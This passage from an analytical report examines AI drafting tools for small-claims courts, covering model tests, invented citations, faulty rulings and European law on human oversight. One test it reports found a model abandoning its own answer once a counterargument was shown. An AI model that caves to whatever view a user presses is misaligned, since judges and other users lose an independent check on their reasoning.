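Some of the conflict may come from how the experiments were designed. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a judge's response to a recommendation depends partly on the design of the trial. If that is right, judges who receive advice on some cases during a study may treat it differently from judges who receive it on every case for years. The model is theoretical, but it is a reason not to apply the result of a short trial directly to a permanent system.

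The objection is weakest when the judge decides first. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas for more than 20 years, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well after he has settled on the outcome. The draft then cannot anchor the outcome, though it can make a weak decision look well reasoned. Using AI this way saves only writing time, so it would save the judge very little in a default judgment, where there is almost nothing to write.

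### Law clerks have always written drafts

The Los Angeles court defends its drafting tool by comparing it to law clerks, but Hochman's warning was about clerks as well as AI. If he is right, the comparison shows only that courts have long tolerated this kind of influence.

Dominguez Braswell's account of her own work supports the comparison. A clerk reads the record, frames the issues, puts events in order and selects the precedents, and the judge accepts much of this without examining each choice. She can describe her process in general but could not list every choice that shaped a ruling. Judges may also be more open to human advice than to scores. In a 1975 study of bail that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges said they weighed many factors but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. An AI draft reads more like a colleague's memo than a score, so judges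 may treat it as they treat human advice.

The comparison fails on several points. A good clerk pushes back, as Dominguez Braswell notes, and can explain why the memo leaves out the tenant's letter. A language model asked the same question writes a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with how it produced the draft. Volume also differs. A clerk who takes an hour per draft gives the judge about eight a day, which the judge can check, whereas software can deliver Vos's 1,000 overnight. However, links to the case file can make an AI draft quicker to check than a clerk's memo.

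In many lower-value cases, the judge has no clerk to write a first draft. For Pakistan's trial judges, an AI draft replaces their own first look at the file, so they lose more independent thinking than judges in courts where someone else already writes the first version. They may also save more time.

### Losing the skill to notice errors

Lord Sales's second worry is about AI's effect over decades. *Sales: Train lawyers of future without AI so they can supervise it* (Hilborne, 2026) reports his argument that lawyers develop judgment through routine work, such as reading 50 cases and gradually learning which ones matter, or drafting a note that somebody more experienced pulls apart. If AI does this work, courts will insist that a human check every AI judgment while removing the training that makes the check possible. In remarks quoted by Legal Cheek, he said the greater long-term danger is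 that people "gradually lose the ability to know whether it has got the answer wrong".

None of the studies of scores and drafts measured judges' skills before and after years of AI use, so they do not test this. The fading influence of Virginia's risk scores and the falling use of JudgeGPT suggest that judges do not inevitably become dependent on such tools. But a judge who uses a risk score still does the research and writing, whereas drafting software takes over the tasks that Sales has in mind.

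Experienced judges who describe using AI safely also rely on skills they learned without it. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). A newly appointed judge who has always worked from AI drafts may lack the knowledge to check a draft this way.

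Sales would keep parts of legal training free of AI. He also names low-value civil disputes as a possible field for experiments with AI decisions. These proposals are in tension because simple claims are repetitive and the stakes are modest, which makes them suitable both for AI and for new judges to learn on.

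## How often the AI is wrong: tests of models and errors found in judgments

How often AI is wrong depends on the task. In recent tests, language models checked formal requirements almost perfectly but failed an official exam in writing judgments. When small models were asked what an earlier case had decided, they usually chose one of the listed answers even if none was correct. Mistakes like these have appeared in real rulings, but nobody knows how many because courts rarely record which rulings were written with AI help.

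### A judgment-writing exam in Poland

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Its cases are not small claims, but its entrance exam gives candidates two hours to write a full judgment from a set of facts, which is close to what a drafting tool does. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models for the 2025 exam: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. The models had the same time limits as the candidates, and the researchers submitted the models' answers without corrections. Unlike the candidates, the models could search statutes and past rulings.

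The official examiners marked the judgments. The researchers then asked another model, GPT-4o, to mark them using the same criteria.

| Model | Examiners' mark (pass mark 50) | GPT-4o's mark | Use of legal provisions, examiners (out of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

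All three models failed the Polish test. Claude reached a largely correct result but cited articles that do not exist and misapplied others. GPT-4.1 misidentified the legal issue and solved a problem that the case did not contain, though its text looked at first glance like a lawyer's work. GPT-4o overlooked these faults and gave each judgment a high mark. A court that relied on its marks would have concluded that all three models were ready for use. An AI grader can miss such errors, which is why the Pakistani study needed lawyers to check its own.

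The models did far better at checking formal requirements, such as whether the appellant had paid the right fee. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 was right 98.6% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 98.1% of the time on dates, sums and numbers. The model only extracted the facts, and ordinary software then calculated the deadline and assembled the standard sentences, which left little chance of invented content. But only 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that called every appeal timely would have been right 96% of the time. As with the Los Angeles default judgments, high average accuracy does not show how many defective files a tool would catch.

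The multiple-choice part of the exam also showed a weakness in testing on old material. On questions from earlier years, the researchers' best search system had raised GPT-4.1's score from 78% to 88%. On the new exam, it raised the score only from 72% to 74%. Los Angeles has reportedly been testing its drafting tool on motions it has already decided, and the tool could likewise do less well on new ones.

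GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet both date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger models, which might well pass. The gap between checking and drafting is more likely to last than the scores, because there is a definite answer to whether a fee receipt is missing but not to whether a legal argument is good.

### The stronger advocate wins more often

A judge should be open to argument, but the better-written argument should not win regardless of the merits. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests how far models acting as judge meet this standard. It uses 15 appeal cases in which the real judges disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview) wrote arguments for both sides of each case, 1,200 in all. The researchers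 then tested 20 set-ups, built on ten models or model families, as judges. They gave each set-up the facts and one argument from each side, written by different models, and asked who should win.

Each advocate argued both sides, assigned at random. If the quality of the argument made no difference, every advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability for a pair of advocates as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are their wins and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points above an even chance. The maximum is 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

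Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on which model was the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The researchers also swapped the order in which the two sides appeared, but only in contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

| Model acting as judge | Strongest advocate's wins against the weakest | Verdicts that changed when the order was swapped |
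|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (3.1 Pro in the order test) | 66–73% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68–73% | 14–17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–79% | 16–18% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 83–91% | 16–24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75–82% | 20–26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76–84% | 22–23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77–85% | 26–27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71–78% | 28–31% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 and Magistral Small | 68–73% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5 nano | 63–72% | 31–58% |

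Each range covers two settings of a model, usually one with more reasoning and one with less. A low score in the middle column can mean that the model sticks to its own view of the law, or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but swapping the order changed 58% of its verdicts, so it was closer to guessing than to independence. The three large commercial models at the top of the table were steadier, but swapping the order, which has no legal relevance, still changed between 11% and 18% of their verdicts.

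These questions were deliberately hard, and a debt two years past the legal time limit leaves much less room for persuasion. The study did not include human judges, whom good advocates also sway. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* that the order of the evidence influences professional judges too. However, in a small claim, a creditor's lawyer often faces a person who has no lawyer. If a drafting tool favours the more polished argument, it will tend to favour the creditor across thousands of cases.

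In most debt cases only one side argues, and a second test by Suttle and Lillis comes closer to that situation. Each model first decided the case from the facts alone, then received an argument for the other side. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answer 7% to 19% of the time. The smaller and open models changed theirs 29% to 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first answer in 55% to 66% of trials when the prompt also included that answer. A judge who questions a draft by arguing the opposite may therefore get a new draft that agrees with the judge's argument, even if the judge has found no fault in the old one.

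All the models in the table now have newer versions or stronger rivals. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview before the researchers finished their experiments, so they used a newer version in the order test.

### Sympathy and prestige

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the simulated appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges and law students. Like the students and unlike the judges, it followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Rewording the instructions did not make it behave more like a judge.

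Posner described a further comparison in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In a dispute over which state's or country's law applied, human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner did not conclude that models make better judges. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want them as judges.

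This rigidity may suit much lower-value work. For example, whether a debt buyer's claim is too old does not depend on whether the debtor deserves sympathy. Rigidity suits other decisions less well, such as whether someone had a good excuse for missing a deadline.

A model that ignores sympathy in one experiment may still respond to irrelevant facts in another. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking) on short invented scenarios. In one, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it intact or breaks it. The student behaves the same way in both versions, but the models rated her moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke the iPad. People in an earlier study raised their ratings by about 0.5 points.

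In a discrimination case with identical facts, the models ordered a prestigious company to pay 1.6 to 3 times as much as an ordinary one, while humans ordered it to pay 3 times as much. An expert witness's prestige mattered less. Naming Yale instead of Ohio State as the witness's university moved the models' answers by at most 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 for humans. The models' answers also varied widely. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

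The comparison with people is rough because Liu, a high-school student, ran each prompt only about ten times and took the human figures from other studies with somewhat different scenarios. All five models now have successors, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer several prompts. The spread in awards is the most useful result for small claims, because a judge who asks once for a suggested sum sees one number and can't tell from it that asking again might produce a very different one.

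### Invented and misused law

Tools that search legal sources before answering make fewer things up than chatbots that answer from memory, but they still make mistakes. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) tested eight such systems, which paired two search methods with four models (GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral). The researchers asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code, then split each answer into statements and checked each one against the evidence. They counted an answer as containing a hallucination if the evidence contradicted or did not support at least one statement.

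The share of affected answers ranged from 8% for a GPT-5 system on the civil code to 48% for a Llama system on data protection. The 8% may be too low. The researchers' table also gives a stricter count, of only the answers that contradict the evidence, and for the same system it is 16.6%, although it should be no higher than the broader count.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. On data protection, the best GPT-5 system made errors in an average of 1.5% of its statements but in 20% of its answers, because a typical answer contained 18 statements. A long draft ruling can therefore contain an error even if almost every sentence is right. The systems also did badly on questions that contained a false assumption, as questions from people without a lawyer often do.

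These were research systems, not products that courts buy. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of commercial tools, found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The researchers tested them in 2024, and both companies have since launched new ones. Mistakes still occur with the newer tools. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found some in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a current Thomson Reuters tool, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), though one brief is not enough to estimate an error rate.

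Newer general chatbots do not always cite more accurately than older ones. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight versions of ChatGPT, each once the free default, on the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. A citation counted as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference, so the figures exclude citations to real cases that do not support the argument. The study did not test GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released.

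Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when the right precedent is not available. The test used 5,314 passages from American judgments, each citing an earlier case. The model had to choose which of five summaries described the decision in that case. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct summary with one from another case and added the option "none of these".

Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose a wrong summary in 38% of those passages, GPT-6 Luna in 67%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81% and the older GPT-4o-mini in 86%. These are small, cheap models that Demir ran with little or no reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. But courts with tight budgets and thousands of cases may well choose cheap models.

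Demir also tried checking Gemini's answers with a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting Gemini's answer only when the decision model agreed cut wrong choices from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages. But the share of passages sent to a person even though the right answer was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 1,000 citations, that means 90 fewer wrong choices and 97 more unnecessary checks.

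### Three faulty orders

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an emergency order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes in public schools. According to MeriTalk, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the statute and relied on declarations from four people with no connection to the case. The state's lawyers asked the judge to correct the order, and he replaced it.

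In June, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against a pharmaceutical company. His opinion quoted the defendants as saying things they had not said and described earlier cases incorrectly. The company's lawyers wrote to him, and he withdrew the opinion.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was responsible, and in October both confirmed that it was, according to the committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025). Neals blamed an intern's use of AI and banned the technology in his chambers, Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders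 Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports.

Both judges said that the orders were released without their usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). On this account, neither error shows automation bias, in which a reviewer trusts the AI's draft too much, because nobody reviewed the drafts.

The third case is *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), from Georgia. Nimat Shahid asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband should not have notified her of the case only by publishing a notice. The court refused in an order that cited two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have written the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in American courts. Shahid pointed out the invented cases on appeal, and the lawyer's reply brief contained 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant, including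 one supporting a request for legal fees. The Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that AI had produced the citations but could not confirm this.

Shahid's case is the closest of the three to an ordinary debt claim. She said she had not received proper notice, and the judge adopted a text that the other side had supplied. Even if the court used an AI drafting tool that it controlled, a false citation could still enter the ruling through a party's papers.

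In all three cases, the losing side had a reason to read the order closely and the means to challenge it. The judges' own checks caught none of the errors before release.

### Judges who disclosed their use

Some judges have openly used AI without any reported error. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a dispute with the British tax authority, the tax tribunal judge Christopher McNall had to decide whether the authority should hand over certain documents. He used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the parties' papers and said so in his decision. He treated the summaries as a first draft, checked that they were accurate and did not use AI for legal research. He wrote that the task was suitable because it was a procedural question he could decide without holding a hearing or judging whether anyone was telling the truth.

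Many lower-value disputes meet the same conditions. But his assurance that the summaries were accurate depends on his having read the documents, so he probably saved time on writing rather than reading.

In 2024 a Dutch judge in Gelderland used ChatGPT in a dispute between neighbours. One had raised the roof of a house, and the other complained that it now shaded his solar panels. To estimate the loss, the judge used ChatGPT's help to put the panels' life at 25 to 30 years and the price of electricity at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, and wrote this in the ruling.

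Both figures were plausible, but a chatbot is a poor source for them. It may produce a figure from its training data without citing a source, and official statistics on electricity prices are easy to find. The judge's disclosure at least allowed the parties to check the figures and challenge them on appeal. If they first learned of the chatbot from the ruling, they could not have done so before it was issued.

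An American appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He described this in a separate opinion and said the answer had not determined the outcome.

Judges who are open about using AI can also draw criticism, which may discourage them from disclosing it. In February 2026, a federal appeals court reviewing a Texas election case remarked on a newspaper interview in which the trial judge had described using AI, although it was unclear whether he had used it in that case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

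### Which errors a quick check catches

The errors in these tests and rulings fall into four types. The examples in the table are invented and use Anna Nowak's £740 energy bill.

| Type of error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | The draft cites a precedent that no court ever decided | Looking up the citation, which takes a minute or two |
| Misread file | The draft says Nowak moved out on 31 May, not 31 March | Opening the linked page, if there is a link |
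| Wrong inference | The draft quotes her tenancy agreement correctly but wrongly concludes that she must pay until the landlord finds a new tenant | Reading the passage and thinking about what it proves |
| Omission | The draft never mentions her letter to the landlord | Reading the whole file, or hearing from Nowak |

Invented authority gets the most attention and is the easiest error to catch. Ordinary software can also catch some misreadings, as the Default Assistant did by matching each quotation to the file. Neither check would catch a genuine quotation that does not support the conclusion. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable, so tests should examine whether the source supports the claim. Demir cites Damien Charlotin's public tracker of AI errors in court, which listed 2,203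 cases in October 2026. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

AI can help with these checks, but it also raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old legal briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them using legal databases. It found 84% of them, including 83% of the misrepresented cases but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Its published scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were about correct citations. Half the excerpts contained planted errors. If errors are rarer in real court papers, a larger share of the warnings will be false, and a busy judge may start to ignore them.

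Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because the draft contains nothing to check. A judge can click every link in a draft, find every quotation accurate and still not know that it leaves out Nowak's letter. In Québec, the tools that quoted statutes also lost points mainly for omissions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats such errors as inherent and aims to point reviewers to facts that a summary may have missed. This makes omissions easier to find, but the software can also overlook some of them.

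### Why reported errors give no rate

In April 2026, the tracker listed 1,345 incidents of invented citations, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). They involved 803 people without lawyers, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. These figures do not show that judges are more careful than litigants or that AI-assisted rulings are safe.

The error rate for rulings that judges made with AI is unknown, because neither the number of faulty rulings nor the total number made with AI is known. Sixteen faulty rulings would be 1% of 1,600 but 0.001% of 1.6 million. The survey of federal judges shows that many have used AI at work, but not in how many rulings. The 16 judges counted are only those whose errors someone noticed, traced to AI and made public. The rise in the total, with 1,264 of the 2,203 cases dating from 2026, may reflect more errors, more AI use or more people looking for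 errors. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, concludes in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) that "we know surprisingly little" about how legal AI performs and how likely it is to make mistakes.

Researchers who test models choose the questions, so they know how many answers they checked and can calculate an error rate. But that rate applies only to those questions and to models that are soon out of date. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which surveys this research, calls each study a snapshot of particular tools on specific tasks. Figures such as 8% or 48% also describe the tool's output before a judge has corrected any mistakes or introduced new ones.

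Errors in lower-value cases are the least likely to be discovered. All three faulty orders surfaced because a losing party, or its lawyer, read them and objected. In a default judgment, the losing party is absent and may not learn of the ruling until bailiffs arrive. For those who do notice an error, an appeal may cost more than the debt. Rulings in small cases also seldom appear in legal databases, where researchers and journalists might find them.

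Lists of invented citations also miss the errors most likely in a default judgment for an energy bill. Such a judgment usually cites no precedents, and its likely errors are a wrong sum, an old address or a missing document. If a tool approved the £220 charged to Anna Nowak after she moved out, the result would look like any other judgment. The Los Angeles researchers found mistakes like these, made by court staff without AI, only by rechecking a random sample of files.

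## What the law requires of the human decision, and the argument over consent

European law gives the parties to a civil dispute the right to a tribunal and limits the decisions that software may make alone. It does not specify how much of the work a judge may leave to software before signing the ruling. Some senior British judges would consider letting machines decide small claims if the parties agreed. But most people sued for a debt never respond to the court, so they cannot give that consent.

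### The right to a tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. It entitles the parties to a civil dispute to a fair and public hearing before "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law", however small the sum in dispute. In *Pönkä v. Estonia* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach because Estonian courts had decided a small claim on paper without explaining why they held no hearing.

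Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, argued that an AI is probably not an independent and impartial tribunal, because its training dictates its answers and it cannot feel mercy or sympathy. He could see both sides, however, and conceded that upbringing shapes human judges too.

The point about emotion fits the legal test for independence poorly, because the Strasbourg court looks at how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure. Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, makes a more fitting point. He notes in *AI and Civil Justice* (2026) that a few large, mainly American companies own the AI platforms and owe the UK no loyalty, whereas judges take an oath. Québec's court had to retest all its AI agents because the model behind them changed just before the launch. If such a model decided cases, its owner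 could change the results without asking the court.

Vos also suggested that if a machine cannot be a tribunal, a court might breach Article 6 every time machine learning informs a judge's decision, and governments might have to soften the article. That seems to go too far. A law clerk is not a tribunal either, and a judge who reads a clerk's memo still decides the case.

Article 6 requires the tribunal to properly examine the parties' arguments and evidence, but a party will rarely be able to prove that a judge failed to do so. In *Kraska v. Switzerland* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights found no breach even though a judge had admitted that he had not had time to read all the papers. A judge who signs an AI draft after a quick look would leave even less evidence of such a failure.

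### The limit on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A judgment for £740 has legal effects. The rule covers ordinary software as well as AI. It protects only individuals, so a small company sued for a debt cannot rely on it.

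The article allows exceptions when a contract between the parties makes full automation necessary, when national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented to it. Estonian payment orders probably fit the second exception, since national law sets out the procedure and lets the debtor object. Enforcement is weak in any case, because data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

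The law's reach depends largely on how courts interpret the word "solely". In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, a lender had refused a loan to a woman with a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

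By the same reasoning, an AI draft could count as the decision if judges almost always sign it. But the ruling concerned a private company's score, whereas a judge is supposed to read the file independently. A high rate of agreement would not settle the matter, because a court would also need to know what the judges did before they signed.

Britain rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The Act generally allows such decisions with safeguards, including the chance to contest them and have a human intervene, unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. "Meaningful" is a better test than whether a human was present, but the definition sets no minimum, so it is unclear whether two minutes with a 55-page debt file would be enough.

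### How the EU AI Act classifies court tools

The EU's AI Act regulates tools according to their purpose. One of its high-risk categories covers AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Suppliers can sell these tools, but they must first meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) set out which systems the European Commission would treat as high-risk.

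| What the tool does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts small claims decisions or payment orders from case data and templates | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Suggests precedents and how they apply to the facts | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk, unless it makes only technical checks |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt, as a narrow or preparatory task |
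| Proofreads a ruling that a judge has written | Exempt, as an improvement to finished human work |
| Compares a judge's own draft with the file and lists facts it does not address | Exempt, if the tool does not suggest answers |
| Builds a timeline of events from the evidence | Outside the category |
| Transcribes hearings, finds delivery addresses or checks that someone paid the court fee | Outside the category |

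A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category by promising that a judge will check the output, because the check does not change what the tool is for. It also cannot avoid the category by splitting a drafting system into parts that look harmless. The European Commission gives the example of a system for repetitive cases that extracts the facts, finds similar past rulings and proposes text for the new one. The fact extraction could be exempt on its own, but the combined system is high-risk. The exemptions also do not apply to a tool that profiles people, for instance by predicting from their personal data whether they will pay.

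The exemption for tools that compare a finished draft with the file fits the evidence on anchoring, because the judge uses them only after reaching a view. Such tools could also catch the error that is hardest to see, a missing fact such as Anna Nowak's letter to her landlord.

The Commission's reasoning about timelines is less convincing. It holds that a timeline organises the evidence without evaluating it. But software that builds one from a long file has to include some events and omit others, and it could leave out Nowak's move on 31 March.

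Checking tools like the Default Assistant in Los Angeles would be hard to classify if a European court used them. Confirming that a sworn declaration is in the file looks like a technical check, but deciding whether the records prove a last payment within the time limit looks more like applying the law to the facts. The Default Assistant does both, and the second task would probably make the whole tool high-risk under the rule on combined systems.

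The draft lists AI that generates payment orders as high-risk, but the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, and Estonia's payment order system seems to work largely that way. The procedure in which software comes closest to deciding may therefore fall outside the Act, even though a tool that only suggests precedents to a judge falls inside it. The high-risk category also excludes tools that the parties use, so a creditor's lawyer may generate thousands of claims with AI without falling under it.

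The European Commission notes in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

#### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the system's user, here the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

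These rules let the judge reject a draft, but they do not require a minimum amount of checking. A judge facing Vos's 1,000 decisions could have a clear way to reject each draft but no time to work out which ones to reject.

The Act's clearest statement on human judges is in its preamble, which states that AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A preamble helps courts interpret the articles but does not create a duty by itself. "Human-driven" is also vague and could cover anything from a judge writing every ruling to a judge approving a batch of drafts.

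#### The new dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU's rules for high-risk court tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. A system already in use on the new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities, which should include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

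A court that introduces a drafting tool in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without having to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act. Article 6 of the Convention and Article 22 of the GDPR apply in the meantime.

### Colombia's ruling T-323

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a ruling for which a judge had used a chatbot. The family of an autistic child had sought an exemption from treatment fees. In early 2023 a judge in Cartagena granted it on appeal and printed his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the ruling.

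The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because the judge had used ChatGPT only after reasoning his way to a decision. It held that AI may assist judges but cannot replace their reasoning. It set out principles for using AI, including transparency, checking the output and protecting personal data. It also told the body that administers the country's courts to issue guidelines.

Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to separating assistance from decision, because it depends on what the judge did and in what order. But that order is hard to verify because usually only the judge knows it. The Constitutional Court could examine the Cartagena judge's questions because he disclosed them. If he had deleted the chat and rewritten the answers in his own words, nobody would have known that he had used AI.

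The ruling is also easiest to apply when a judge has already reasoned out the case and needs AI only for polishing, which is where AI adds least. The Pakistani judges who asked JudgeGPT what the outcome should be came much closer to letting AI replace the judge, which the Colombian court ruled out.

### Which decisions should stay with a human

Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and England's most senior judge, told a parliamentary committee, "We are not talking about AIs doing the judging," according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). Her colleagues have gone further in considering whether AI could decide cases, usually using small claims as their example.

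Vos would allow machine decisions if the parties give free and fully informed consent and Parliament changes the law after a careful debate. He is sure that only legislation can remove the right to a human judge, whatever Article 6 means. He leaves open whether everyone should keep a final appeal to a human.

Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, predicted that courts would at first use AI deciders only by agreement, but that acceptance would "rapidly become automatic" because machines are so much faster and cheaper. This is in tension with his first condition, informed consent, because people who accept a machine by habit, as they accept website terms, have hardly given it. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports that he said in February that one of the questions needing an urgent answer is when someone should be able to consent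 to a machine-made ruling.

As evidence that people accept such decisions, Vos cites eBay, which reportedly resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. But people may accept a machine's decision there partly because it is not final. A buyer who loses can still go to court, and eBay cannot send bailiffs to enforce the result.

Lord Sales also starts with the parties' consent. According to Hilborne, he suggested that they might choose AI for a particular class of dispute, and noted that European human rights law already lets people waive Article 6 rights if the waiver is informed and voluntary. He also proposed a model that need not depend on consent, in which AI decides first and a human court can review the result. The European Court of Human Rights already accepts something similar when a specialist public body makes the first decision. Lord Sales described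 low-value civil disputes as an obvious field for experiment and serious criminal trials as a very different matter.

#### A question for voters

Lord Briggs calls this a democratic question that judges should not settle, because the public will use the courts and pay for them. He expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people who draft them with AI, and doubts that taxpayers will fund enough judges to hear them. He thinks using AI only for summaries and research would not save enough time to cope with the claims.

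From discussions during a review of the courts he completed in 2016, Lord Briggs guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle bought on eBay, but would want a human to decide cases where someone could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or face financial ruin. He expects the line between the two kinds of case to move.

The sum in dispute is a poor guide to which side of his line a case falls on. A £740 judgment is minor for an energy supplier, but in England it can stay on a public register for six years and make it harder for Anna Nowak to borrow money or rent a flat. Several small debts can also add up to financial ruin, which is on his list.

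Lord Briggs also asks whether litigants would really be getting a human judge if AI analysed the case and wrote the ruling, and the judge only reviewed it. He leaves the question open but wants courts to be completely transparent about how far AI assists or replaces judges, because voters could not otherwise make the choice he wants to give them.

#### The value of a human judge

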